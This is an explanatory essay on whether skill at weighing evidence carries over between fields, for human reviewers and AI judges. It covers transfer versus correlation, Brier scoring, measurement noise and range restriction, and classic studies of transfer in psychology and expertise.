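# Does skill at weighing evidence in one field carry over to another, in people and in AI judges?

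## What it means for reasoning skill to carry over

Skill at weighing evidence is the ability to work out, from data and arguments, which claims are true and how sure of them to be. Psychologists and educators have long asked whether this skill carries over from one field to another. The same question now arises for AI judges, which are AI models that people use to grade, compare or check answers, arguments or other work. In both cases, people would like to use a record in one domain as a reason to trust the person or model in another. A domain is a set of questions that share subject matter, kinds of evidence and ways of checking answers.

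Suppose a reviewer judges disputed claims about new drugs. Larger trials later settle 200 of these claims and show that the reviewer was right about 170 (85 per cent). A health ministry then asks the same reviewer to judge claims about diet and disease. Whether the reviewer is a person or an AI model, the ministry has to decide how much weight to give the 85 per cent.

### Transfer, correlation and level

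That depends on what the ministry wants to know. It might be asking whether a reviewer who gets better at judging drug trials by studying more of them will also get better at ruling on diet. Psychologists call this transfer, a change in performance in one domain caused by learning in another. If the change is for the worse, they call it negative transfer.

Or the ministry might be choosing among many candidates, with only their drug records to go on. Then it needs to know whether the people who are good at drug claims tend to be the ones who are good at diet claims. This is a matter of cross-domain correlation, which is how closely a ranking by skill in one domain matches the ranking in another. Nobody has to learn anything for the match to be close. Perhaps the same people are quick, or careful, or had a good statistics teacher at school. (Where many different tests all correlate, a single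 statistical dimension, a general factor, may account for much of the pattern.)

And the ministry might simply want to know whether this reviewer is good enough at diet claims to rely on.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Five reviewers take a test on drug claims and a test on diet claims. They then take a course on drug trials and repeat both tests. The ministry will rely only on reviewers who score at least 80 per cent on the diet test.

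| Reviewer | Drugs, before course | Drugs, after course | Diet, before course | Diet, after course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 91% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 87% | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 74% | 82% | 57% | 57% |
| 4 | 69% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 62% | 73% | 51% | 51% |

Every drug score went up and no diet score moved, so there was no transfer. (A real experiment would also need a group that skipped the course, because people often improve just by sitting a test twice.) The two rankings still almost match. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely they match. It is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of reviewers and D is the sum of the squared differences between each reviewer's two ranks. Only Reviewers 1 and 2 swap places, so D is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. But the ministry should hire none of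 the reviewers, because the best diet score is 63 per cent on true-or-false claims, where guessing would get about 50.

The correlation would still be 0.9 if every diet score rose by thirty points, because it depends only on rank order. A course that raised everybody's diet score by ten points would be a clear case of transfer, but it would leave the ranking unchanged. If diet claims were so easy that everybody scored 95 or 96 per cent, the ranking would be mostly luck, and the ministry could hire anyone available.

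### What puts two domains near or far

Skill should carry over more between domains that are alike. A mechanic who can repair one car can usually repair the next model with much the same engine, which psychologists call near transfer. A chess player who applies principles from chess to running a political campaign is attempting far transfer. It is hard to define what makes two domains alike, and researchers have often not tried. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational studies from 2003 to 2009 which found that many offered no conceptual definition of transfer, and they connect this with the field's inconsistent findings.

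The best-known attempt to organize the research is *When and where do we apply what we learn?* by the psychologists Barnett and Ceci (2002), which sorts a century of studies along nine dimensions. Three of these concern content, meaning what the learner carries across. The first is whether the learned skill is a fixed procedure or a broad principle. The second is how performance changes, for example in speed or accuracy. The third is the demand on memory, which is heavier if the learner has to remember, unprompted, that the old lesson applies.

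The other six dimensions concern context. Here they are, with made-up examples about a reviewer who learned to weigh evidence from written reports of drug trials.

| Context | Nearer | Farther |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Vaccine trials | Disputed paintings |
| Physical context | The same office | A courtroom |
| Temporal context | The next day | Ten years later |
| Functional context | Another training exercise | A ruling with money at stake |
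| Social context | Working alone again | Sitting on a committee |
| Modality | Another written report | Live oral testimony |

Whether people must remember to use a skill without being prompted deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes students who learned a concept well but don't notice that it applies to a new problem, and others who notice but can't apply it. An experimenter who tells people to use what they learned yesterday removes the need to notice, but a reviewer assessing a diet study gets no such prompt.

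Barnett and Ceci conclude that a single average figure for far transfer would be misguided because it would combine studies that differ on too many dimensions. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions and no tests of other important conditions. This helps explain why one psychologist could write in 1993 that reviewers almost all agree that little transfer occurs, while another could write in 1998 that numerous studies show critical thinking transferring to new settings. Both may be right about the studies they had in mind. Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy has no common unit for comparing distances on different dimensions, so it doesn't show whether a ten-year gap puts two tasks farther apart than a move from medicine to history.

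A further difficulty for the ministry is that drug research and diet research look similar, with papers full of relative risks and confidence intervals, but form their comparison groups differently. A drug trial assigns the treatment at random, so the groups start out roughly equal. Most diet studies record what people chose to eat, and people who eat a lot of vegetables may also smoke less and earn more. A reviewer used to drug trials may check the sample size and the dropout rate, find both in order, and miss this problem. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) treats this kind of case as central to expert error: two domains share vocabulary and professional setting but differ in their causal mechanisms, and the expert sees enough resemblance to reason as usual. The argument is theoretical and gives no rate for such errors, but it suggests that a domain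 that looks similar may be more dangerous than one that looks foreign, where the expert would at least slow down.

Negative transfer of this sort typically causes trouble only early on, because learners correct for it with experience. But a reviewer who rules on only a handful of diet claims never gets past the early stage, and even experienced reviewers can't correct for it if nobody finds out which claims were true.

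### How to score a judge

The percentage of correct answers is a crude measure of skill. If 85 per cent of the drug claims were true, a reviewer could score 85 per cent by answering "true" every time. The measure also leaves out confidence, though a reviewer who is 55 per cent confident in a wrong answer has made a smaller mistake than one who is 99 per cent confident in it.

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to score weather forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what people now call the Brier score. In its common form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A reviewer who gives a claim an 80 per cent chance of being true scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false.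 Lower scores are better, and a reviewer who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version gives exactly double these values for yes-or-no questions, so scores from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies use the same version.

The score depends on two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the reviewer gives 80 per cent to each of 100 claims, about 80 should be true, and if only 65 are, the reviewer is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Discrimination is the ability to give different judgments to cases that differ.

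Suppose there are 100 claims, and half are true.

- Xenia gives every claim 50 per cent. Her calibration is perfect, her discrimination is nil, and her Brier score is 0.25.
- Yusuf gives 90 per cent to fifty claims, of which 45 are true, and 10 per cent to the other fifty, of which 5 are true. His calibration is perfect too, but he can tell the claims apart. He scores 0.09.
- Zoe sorts the claims into the same two piles as Yusuf and labels them 60 and 40 per cent. Her discrimination equals his. Her labels are 30 points too timid, and she scores 0.18.

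Each of these Brier scores equals miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the label on a pile and the share of true claims in it. It is 0.3², or 0.09, for Zoe and zero for the other two. Resolution measures how well a person sorts the claims. It is the average squared gap between the share of true claims in each pile and the share overall, which is 0.4², or 0.16, for Yusuf and Zoe. Uncertainty depends only on the claims, and equals p(1 − p) if a share p of them is true. Here it is 0.25, so Zoe's score is 0.09 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.18.

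Wilson's teaching slides for Environment Canada, *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, treat calibration, which meteorologists call "reliability", separately from discrimination. It is useful to separate them across domains too, because one can carry over without the other. A reviewer who knows nothing about diet, and is aware of this, can answer 50 per cent to everything and stay well calibrated while being no use to the ministry. Zoe's fault is much easier to correct, because anyone with enough settled cases can work out that the claims she rates at 60 per cent should be rated at 90.

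The uncertainty term also makes raw Brier scores unreliable for comparing domains. If only one diet claim in ten is true, a reviewer who says 10 per cent every time scores 0.09, the same as Yusuf, without distinguishing true claims from false ones. The usual remedy is a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the judge's Brier score to the score from always stating the overall rate. Yusuf's skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, and the reviewer's is 0.

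### Why correlations often come out too low

Even with good scores in both domains, the correlation between them can badly understate how closely the two skills go together.

Part of the reason is noise. On a test of twenty true-or-false claims, a reviewer whose real accuracy is 75 per cent will often score 65 or 85 by luck alone. Luck blurs the ranking in each domain, and two blurred rankings match less well than two sharp ones. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, defines the reliability of a set of scores as the proportion of their variance that does not come from measurement error, and gives the correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

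true r = observed r / √(reliability A × reliability B)

If the observed correlation is 0.40 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, the estimated correlation after correcting for measurement error is 0.40 / √(0.60 × 0.70), or about 0.62.

Test length can greatly affect the correlation a study observes between domains. Suppose reviewers' true accuracy averages about 75 per cent in both domains, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A test of 20 claims per domain then has a reliability of about 0.41, and a test of 200 has about 0.87. If the true correlation is 0.62, the expected observed correlation is about 0.25 with the shorter tests and about 0.54 with the longer ones. Readers could easily mistake these for conflicting findings.

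The correction has limits, and Schumacker repeats several listed by the psychologist Paul Muchinsky. It does not improve the tests or their power to predict, and corrected figures are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones. It can also produce impossible results. For example, an observed correlation of 0.60 with reliabilities that multiply to 0.30 is corrected to 1.10, a sign that the errors were not random. Errors that the two tests share, for instance because one biased grader marked both, raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it. The corrected figure may also not be the one a user needs. The ministry has only the noisy drug scores to choose by. To estimate how well they predict real skill at diet claims, it should correct for the diet test alone, which gives 0.40 / √0.70, or about 0.48.

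Selection also lowers correlations. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* (2024) gives the example of college students, among whom intelligence may correlate only weakly with later success because they differ less in intelligence than the general population. Statisticians call this restriction of range. The invented table shows the same problem on a small scale. A study that admitted only reviewers who scored 80 per cent or more on drugs would include just Reviewers 1 and 2, and the one who scored higher on drugs scored lower on diet.

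*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022), for example, compared 27 conscripts' scores on an entrance test with their course scores. The army had picked them for high marks first on a general ability test and then on the entrance test itself, so both tests were likely to correlate only weakly with course scores.

Research on expertise constantly faces the problem of restricted range, because experts by definition come from one end of the skill scale. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared two chess databases of about 120,000 players each. The International Chess Federation at first recorded only master-level players, while the German federation recorded all its members, including beginners. Skill rises steeply with age in the early years in the German data, but only slightly in the international data, because those players were already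 strong when they entered the database. Standardizing both sets of ratings did not remove the difference. The study was about age and chess skill, but a restricted range can also weaken the observed relationship between skill in two domains, especially among Nobel laureates. The same problem would affect a ranking of AI judges that included only the best models.

Noise and selection also make each other's effects worse. Suppose that real skill in A and real skill in B correlate at 0.60 in the general population, and both tests have a reliability of 0.70. The observed correlation in a study of the general population should be about 0.42. Suppose another study tests only experts, whose real skill in A has half the standard deviation. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation between their real skills is about 0.35. The tests are also less reliable for experts, because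 luck affects scores as much as before while the real differences are smaller. The observed correlation should therefore be about 0.17. A reader who saw only that figure would probably conclude that skill in A has almost nothing to do with skill in B.

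## Does training in one field improve reasoning in another?

To show transfer, researchers have to train people in one domain and test them in another. A correlation between two skills cannot show it, no matter how well it is measured. Researchers have done this kind of training and testing for more than a century, at first to settle an argument about what schools should teach.

### Formal discipline and identical elements

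For most of recorded history, educated people believed that studying hard subjects improves the mind in general, a view psychologists call formal discipline. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) traces it to Plato, who urged the leading men of the state to study arithmetic because it made even dull people quicker. The Romans added grammar, medieval scholars added logic, and the humanists added Latin and Greek.

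Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, argued that practice at one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. They denied that people have a general power of observation or attention that practice could strengthen, and described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

In one of Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, six people guessed the areas of pieces of paper in many shapes. They then practised on rectangles, often for a thousand guesses or more, looking up the true area after each guess. Finally, they guessed the areas of the original pieces again, without feedback. By the end of practice, their average error on the practice rectangles was about 2 square centimetres. On test rectangles of the same shape, their average error fell from about 14 to about 7. On triangles,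 circles and other shapes of similar size, it fell only from about 18 to about 14, and two of the six people got worse. Thorndike and Woodworth describe no untrained comparison group, so even this small gain may not have come from the practice.

One person did far better than the rest on the other shapes, cutting an average error of 28 to about 5. During practice, this person had noticed a tendency to err in one direction and formed a habit of correcting for it. Thorndike and Woodworth count that habit as an identical element, so an element can be broader than the look of a particular rectangle. A drug reviewer who has learned to correct for a bias toward famous laboratories could use the same habit on diet studies. But defining elements this broadly makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can explain almost any case of transfer by finding a shared element afterwards.

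They also relied on unpublished work by Naomi Norsworthy, who found no correlation between noticing misspelled words and multiplying accurately. They accepted that a correlation would not prove transfer, but thought the lack of one ruled it out. That inference is too strong, because training that helps everyone equally leaves their rankings unchanged.

In a later part of the series, Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise marking every printed word that contained both *e* and *s*, then tested them on marking other things. Lehman and colleagues sum up Thorndike's research of this kind as showing little transfer. All of it measured how well people did on a new task straight away. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that training might help people learn a new task faster even if it didn't improve their initial performance. For example, someone used to reviewing drug trials might be no better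 than a novice when they first review diet studies, but much better than the novice after a month.

### Noticing that an old solution applies

If a principle can count as a shared element, it should be able to link problems that look nothing alike. Gick and Holyoak tested this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), using a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through on the way, while weak rays would harm neither. The task is to find a way to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue.

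The best answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour at once from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Hardly anyone thinks of this unaided. Gick and Holyoak gave some students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits the army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together.

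The table shows how many students then found the solution to the tumour problem, at least in part.

| Preparation | Students | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story to hand, with a hint that it might help | 47 | 76% |
| Fortress story memorized among three, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story memorized among three, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story memorized alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |

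The experimenters hinted only that a story might help, without explaining how. Students who got no hint remembered the fortress story just as well as those who did, recalling about 34 of its 43 propositions compared with 32. They presumably could have applied it too, but 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of them noticed the connection. Among the students who had memorized the fortress story alone, another 35 per cent solved the problem once the experimenters told them to use it.

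These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students who got the hint did significantly better. Needham and Begg (1991) reported that stating the principle explicitly rarely led people to use it unprompted, whereas Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that reading two similar stories did. But Spencer and Weisberg (1986) found no such benefit when a new experimenter handed out the tumour problem in a different ink and typeface, a much smaller change than moving from drug trials to diet studies.

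Examples can also mislead. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Doctors cannot operate on the patient in the problem, but eight of the ten students who read this version suggested some kind of operation, compared with five of ten who had read no story. In a larger experiment, students who read the original fortress story proposed fewer alternatives to its solution, an average of 1.2 compared with 2.1 for students who read no story. A reviewer who has a favourite explanation from drug trials may likewise stop looking for others.

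All this suggests that reminders could help as much as extra teaching. If the ministry's form for diet studies included a question about how the comparison groups were formed, reviewers would not have to remember the lesson unprompted.

### Chess, music and memory training

Cognitive training is a modern version of formal discipline. Chess, music lessons and memory exercises all require memory and concentration, so their promoters hope that they strengthen these capacities and improve schoolwork and reasoning as a result. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, but able people may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it.

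Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, therefore carried out three meta-analyses, which pooled the results of many experiments on children and young adolescents. The outcomes included intelligence, memory, mathematics and literacy. The figures below give the trained children's advantage in standard deviations. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one does another engaging activity so that its expectations and excitement are similar to the trained group's.

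| Training | All studies | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

An advantage of 0.34 standard deviations would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, while an advantage of 0.03 would move the child to the 51st. Most of the apparent benefit of music lessons thus seems to come from doing something new and expecting it to help. Near transfer changed little with the type of control group. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.46 standard deviations compared with passive controls and 0.44 compared with active ones.

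In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples, 1,555 effect sizes and 21,968 people, from children to the elderly. They also included video games and exercise games among the training programmes. Near transfer from working-memory training averaged 0.30. It fell to 0.19 when they kept only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. For far transfer, the averages for different programmes and age groups ranged from 0.04 to 0.19 before these adjustments and from −0.03 to 0.02 after them.

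Small studies probably explain much of the early excitement. The typical experiment had about 20 people in each group, but it would have needed about 175 per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a realistic effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

Researchers who work on cognitive training have not accepted this conclusion. In 2019, 48 of them signed an article by Green and colleagues, which Gobet and Sala quote and answer in *Cognitive training*. The article assumes that each type of training will have its own pattern of effects. If so, an average over all types could hide a few that work.

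Gobet and Sala reply that we can test whether some programmes work and others don't. If so, results would differ by more than chance allows, and for far transfer they found little or no such variation. They use an example from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, which lists 30 simulated studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. A computer drew the 30 correlations at random from a population with a single true correlation of 0.33. They ranged from −0.10 to 0.56 and looked higher in large organizations than in small ones, and a reader could easily invent a theory to explain this chance difference.

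This answer is good for the programmes tested, but one of the methods behind it is somewhat suspect. Where a test for publication bias gave no evidence of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. This pushes the averages towards zero and may make the programmes look more alike than they are. But the largest average was only 0.19 before any correction, so the rule cannot explain why far transfer looks small.

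The results are strong evidence against the idea that doing anything mentally demanding improves thinking in general. But none of these programmes taught people how to weigh evidence; learning chess openings, for example, doesn't teach someone that small samples are unreliable.

### Teaching rules of evidence

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample is more likely to resemble the population it comes from. The participants were 347 adults and high-school students from New Jersey. Some read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of various sizes from an urn of red and blue gumballs. Some read three worked examples, all about things people can measure objectively. A third group did both, in about 25 minutes.

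All participants then wrote answers to everyday problems, 15 of which involved the law of large numbers. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. In a good answer, the participant points out that Keith has seen only a handful of plays.

People with no training used some statistical idea in 42 per cent of their answers. The figure was 56 per cent for those who had learned the rule, 54 per cent for those who had read the examples, and 64 per cent for those who had done both. Statistical answers became better as well as more frequent, so the share of all answers that were good statistical ones doubled, from about 23 per cent with no training to about 46 per cent with both the rule and the examples.

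People who had read only examples about measurable things improved as much on problems about slot machines and matters of taste, such as choosing a college, as on problems about measurable things. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, each trained group read examples from a different one of these three areas. All three groups did better than the untrained students, and none had a consistent advantage in the area it had studied.

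But the trained groups had help noticing where the law of large numbers applied, because their test booklets said it might be useful in many of the problems, much like the hint in the fortress experiments. The hint was not enough on its own. A group that got only encouragement and a one-sentence definition did no better than people with no training. This does not show whether the trained groups would have done as well without the hint. People clearly still found it difficult to notice where the law applied. Across all groups, they reasoned statistically on 75 per cent of the problems where chance was obvious but on only 33 per cent of those about personal impressions. When they did reason statistically, the quality of their answers differed much less between the types of problem.

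Fong and colleagues caution that they tested people immediately after the lesson and that their three areas were very broad. They suspect that training in something narrower, such as sports, would have carried over less evenly. Trained people were also slightly more likely to misapply the lesson. On three problems that seemed to call for an objection to sample size, although the sample was large, about 16 per cent of trained people made that objection, against 10 per cent of the others.

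An essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* argues that people can learn statistical principles for everyday use in under an hour, but it relies on these same experiments, so it is not independent support for their findings.

### What graduate students learn

Lehman and colleagues asked whether ordinary university teaching has similar effects. They tested students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan at the start of graduate school and again two years later. They also compared separate groups of first-year and third-year students.

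Some questions were about statistics and research methods. In one, a mayor credits the police chief with a 12 per cent fall in crime, and the student must pick the fact that would most weaken this claim. The answer is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two nearest cities of similar size. Other questions were about conditional rules, of the form "if p, then q". For example, an official has to check that everyone entering a country has had a cholera injection. Each health form shows a traveller's status on one side and injections on the other. The official needs to turn over only the forms marked "entering" and those that list no cholera injection.

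Psychology and medical students improved significantly in statistics and methods, but law and chemistry students did not. Over the two years, law, medical and psychology students all improved on conditional rules, while chemistry students showed no gain. Lehman and colleagues attribute these differences to what each field teaches. Psychologists and doctors have to deal with uncertain causes and unequal groups, and lawyers get a lot of practice with permissions and obligations. Chemistry students, at least in the early years, mostly study causes that reliably produce their effects.

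A partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first-year with third-year students in psychology and chemistry. Third-years did much better than first-years among students of social, personality, developmental and clinical psychology, but not among those in the more biological and experimental branches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each year, adjusted for differences in admission scores.

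| Questions | Social-science psychology | Natural-science psychology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and methods | 41 → 64 | 47 → 36 | 29 → 34 |
| Conditional rules | 33 → 52 | 53 → 36 | 39 → 31 |
| Verbal reasoning | 51 → 56 | 42 → 46 | 50 → 51 |

The drops among natural-science psychologists were not statistically significant, and there were only eight or nine such students in each year. Both branches learn statistics formally, but Lehman and colleagues suspect that the social scientists get more practice applying it to everyday events. The two branches differed most on everyday questions, which fits that explanation.

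The students chose their own fields, so those who chose psychology might have improved more than the chemists whatever they had studied. Some simpler explanations look unlikely, though. The Michigan students who took the test twice had started with similar scores on statistics and conditional rules in all four fields, and in separate checks on medical and law students, taking the test a second time did not by itself raise scores on these questions. The chemistry result is the least certain because only 18 chemists took the test both times.

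### Do rules carry over better than practised skills?

Lehman and colleagues conclude that a version of formal discipline is correct, but it is much narrower than Plato's. Chemistry is as hard as psychology, yet its students did not become better at spotting a missing control group. The results fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory about as well if an abstract rule can count as an identical element. The two theories then differ mainly over how abstract a shared element can be, and the statistical experiments suggest that it can be quite abstract.

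Abstract training does not always carry over. Lehman and colleagues describe 1986 experiments by Cheng and others in which an entire course in formal logic failed to improve people's performance on conditional rules, but a brief lesson about obligations did improve it. This is probably because people already roughly understand obligations, and the danger of judging from one case, so teaching can refine that understanding. They have much less understanding of the rules of formal logic for teaching to build on.

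This matters for courses in critical thinking, which try to teach reasoning directly. Sala and Gobet advise schools to concentrate on the content of particular subjects rather than general problem-solving. Lehman and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite 1986 work by Herrnstein and others, who taught schoolchildren to analyse arguments and check them for consistency. The children did better on intelligence tests and wrote better arguments. Sala and Gobet's advice seems right for exercises meant to strengthen memory or intelligence, but their meta-analyses did not test lessons on control groups or sample size. Rules about these apply in so many subjects that teaching them in only one would be wasteful. The sensible compromise is probably to teach each rule once and then practise it on examples from several fields, since the people who got both the rule and examples did best in the New Jersey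 experiment.

No experiment here directly compared rules with practised skills, so it is hard to say how much better rules carry over. The gain of 22 percentage points in New Jersey was on a test designed around the lesson, whereas the chess and music studies mostly used general tests, on which scores would be harder to raise.

It is also uncertain how long the gains last. Sala and colleagues left out later follow-ups because there were so few. Fong and colleagues did find benefits from statistics courses even when they disguised the test as an opinion survey, which at least removes classroom cues. They also asked people why a traveller is usually disappointed when returning to a restaurant where the first meal was superb. About 5 per cent of students with no statistical training suggested that the first meal might have been lucky, compared with about 80 per cent of scientists at a research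 laboratory. Nearly all the scientists had doctorates and had taken many statistics courses, but some of the difference must come from the kind of person who becomes a scientist.

The ministry would also want to know how well people assign probabilities to real disputed claims, judged by which claims turn out to be true. These experiments did not measure that. They scored people on whether they used the right principle or chose the answer that experts prefer. A reviewer could learn to mention sample size in every report and still be no better at telling good claims from bad ones.

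## How experts do when tested outside their field

Researchers can also test experts on a problem from another field. They usually compare insiders, who work in that field, with outsiders, who are experts in something else, and with novices. If the outsiders match the insiders at some part of the task and the novices do worse, experts in both fields probably share that skill. If the outsiders do no better than the novices, the skill probably depends on knowing the field.

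Such comparisons can't prove that training in one field improves reasoning in another, because people who become professors may have reasoned unusually well before they had any training. They also don't show how closely skill in one field correlates with skill in another, since researchers rarely score the same experts in their own field. But they are relevant to whether the ministry can rely on its drug reviewer to assess diet claims.

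### Designing a study in someone else's specialty

Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) asked four groups to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and to explain how they would increase production. The groups were political scientists who specialized in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialized in other areas such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes the results.

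Both groups of political scientists spent a long time defining the problem, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists, like the undergraduates, spent little time defining it and made many concrete proposals. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument.

Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the skills to reason outside chemistry but lacked the knowledge to use them. It is hard to build a long argument about collective farms without knowing how they work. A long argument also isn't necessarily a good one. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn against judging expertise by the type of reasoning and look instead for superior performance that an expert can reproduce. Nobody tried the proposals on a Soviet farm, so the experiment shows how each group reasoned but not which group was right.

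A 1993 experiment by Schraagen, which Schunn and Anderson also describe, came closer to measuring quality. Participants designed a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a third brand. Psychology professors from other specialties were as systematic as experts on the senses, and more systematic than students. But a separate group of experts on the senses rated the designs from their own field much higher. The designs by professors from other specialties were logical but unlikely to work, for practical reasons.

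Schunn and Anderson then ran their own experiment with four psychology professors who study memory, six professors of social or developmental psychology who had published little or nothing on memory, and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups of professors had similar experience and publication records.

Participants had to find out whether either of two theories explains the spacing effect, which is that people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. According to the first, people link a memory to the context in which they study, so spaced sessions link it to more varied contexts, one of which is likely to resemble the test. According to the second, the mind uses the gaps between encounters to estimate how long it will need the information. Participants had 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer, which gave them simulated results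 based on a model of memory.

Schunn and Anderson counted a skill as general if people could apply it without knowing any facts about memory research. The table splits the students by their scores on a mathematics entrance test. Its first three rows show general skills and the last shows a local one.

| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students, higher maths | Students, lower maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
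| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke rules for choosing sensible values to compare (average) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment that was far too easy or too hard | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

An experiment can't show which way of studying works better if nearly everyone in it remembers everything. Anyone can learn that rule, but it takes experience with memory tests to foresee which ones will be too easy. The 17 per cent is one psychologist out of six, and the differences in that row could be due to chance. The pattern was clearer when Schunn and Anderson combined all the skills of each type. On ten general skills, the two groups of professors did equally well, and far better than the students. On three local skills, the memory researchers did much better than everyone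 else, and the other psychologists did no better than the undergraduates.

The simulated results contradicted the first theory. All four memory researchers worked this out, but far fewer of the other participants did. The outsiders used good methods, but these did not reliably lead them to the right answer.

Mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain the professors' lead in general skills, because the two groups of students differed only slightly on those skills. But the experiment included only ten professors, all psychologists. Schunn and Anderson argue that social and memory psychologists are further apart than they look, since they go to different conferences and publish in different journals, but they learn similar statistics and often work in the same building. The chemists in the Soviet experiment were tested much further from their own field, and that experiment found no sign of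 a shared skill.

### Historians on the web

Historians judge sources for a living by asking who wrote a document, when and why, and these seem like the right questions to ask about a website too. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, tested ten history professors, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants evaluated live websites and could leave a page to search elsewhere.

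In one task, participants judged two articles about bullying. The first was on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The second was on the website of the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, they judged an article about the minimum wage on the website of a self-described nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. In a third task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure in California. The table shows average scores.

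| | Maximum | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the small paediatric group | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the large paediatric academy | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Finding who was behind the minimum-wage site | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Finding who funded the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact-checker considered the large academy more reliable than the small group. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 60 per cent of the students preferred the small group.

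The fact-checkers did well largely because they left the small group's page quickly, after about half a minute on average, and looked up the organization elsewhere, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The historians stayed nearly three times as long, and two of them never left. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references, mostly as a reason to trust it. References are a fairly good sign in a history journal, where editors and reviewers have looked at them, but anyone can add a list of references to a web page.

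Habits that help historians in an archive sometimes hindered them here. Historians learn to prefer primary sources, so one who was looking for the lawsuit's backer went straight to the original court document. The historian spent almost three minutes on it, but it didn't mention the backer. Another historian tried to investigate the minimum-wage site but didn't know how to phrase the search, and got a page of results from the organization being investigated.

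The historians knew that they should ask who was behind a source, but many either didn't think to ask this about a website or didn't know how to find out. The first problem resembles that of the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't think to apply it to the tumour. The second is a lack of local knowledge. The experiment doesn't show which problem was more common, but both seem fairly easy to fix. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, 2021) cites several earlier studies in which school and college students got better at judging online material after teachers taught them the fact-checkers' strategies.

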